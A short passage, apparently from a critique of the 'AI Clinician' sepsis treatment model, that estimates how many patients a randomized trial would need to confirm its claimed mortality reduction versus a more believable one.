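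A randomized trial could settle the question, but the number of patients it needs depends on how large the benefit is. If the AI Clinician cut hospital mortality from 16.4% to 2%, as its estimated value implies, about 60 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a more believable reduction, to 14.4%, would take about 5,000 patients in each group.
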